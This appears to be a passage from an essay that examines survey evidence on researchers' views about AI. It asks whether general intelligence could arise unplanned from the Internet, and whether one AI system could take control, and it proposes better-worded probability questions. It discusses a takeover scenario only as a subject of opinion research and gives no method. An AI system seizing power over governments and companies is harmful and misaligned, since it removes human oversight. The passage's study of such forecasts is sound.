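No published survey appears to have asked researchers whether general intelligence could arise unplanned from the Internet. The closest is Müller and Bostrom's survey, which asked respondents to choose from a list the approaches that might contribute most to high-level machine intelligence. They could choose as many as they liked, and 13.6% chose "swarm intelligence", in which many simple programs or robots solve a problem together by following local rules. Cognitive science was the most common choice, at 47.9%.

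The result is weak evidence about whether intelligence could arise unplanned from the Internet. Engineers who work on swarm intelligence design the rules and choose the problem, so any success would be planned. A respondent could also reject swarm methods and still believe that a network of capable AI agents might reach general intelligence, a possibility that few people discussed in 2012.

IDM quotes one specialist in the MIT study who came close to the subject, worrying that if 100 or 200 agents were linked across several continents, "no one would know what was going on". This worry is about auditing networks of agents, and it doesn't imply that the agents would together become generally intelligent. If asked, most researchers might well reject the claim that intelligence could arise from the Internet's cables alone, but nobody has published the numbers. Their views on whether it could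 arise from a patchwork of agents are even harder to guess.

### How far "most researchers" is justified

The statement about takeover goes further than the evidence. The only majority that directly supports it is perhaps 14 people, who answered a loosely worded question before ChatGPT existed. The larger surveys support a narrower statement, that the typical respondent thought superintelligence unlikely within two years of human-level AI. That may no longer be the typical view, because the clearest results date from 2022 or earlier.

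The word "discount" adds to the confusion. A researcher who thinks there is a 20% chance that one system will take control expects it not to happen, but 20% is far too high to ignore. A researcher who puts the chance at 0.1% does discount it. In a poll that offers only "unite" and "fragment", both would give the same answer.

Nobody has measured how many researchers think intelligence could arise unplanned from the Internet, so claims about what "most researchers" believe have no support in either direction. An argument that such intelligence is unlikely to arise has to rely on the lack of a learning signal and the failure of the experiments to produce general intelligence.

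A better survey would ask for probabilities. For the takeover claim, it could ask, "What is the chance that, within 20 years of the first AGI, one AI system or one group that controls AI will be able to overrule all other governments, companies and AI systems combined?" A follow-up could ask whether the AI or its owners would be in charge. For the Internet claim, it could ask for the chance that the first general intelligence will be a network that nobody intended to be generally intelligent. Because wording affects answers so much, half the respondents should get each question phrased differently.

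Answers from about 150 randomly chosen researchers would be enough to distinguish a 58% majority from an even split, and AI Impacts already gets more than a thousand responses. Persuading sceptics and staff at the leading AI companies to reply is harder, but it matters because a large sample doesn't help if the people who answer differ systematically from those who don't.
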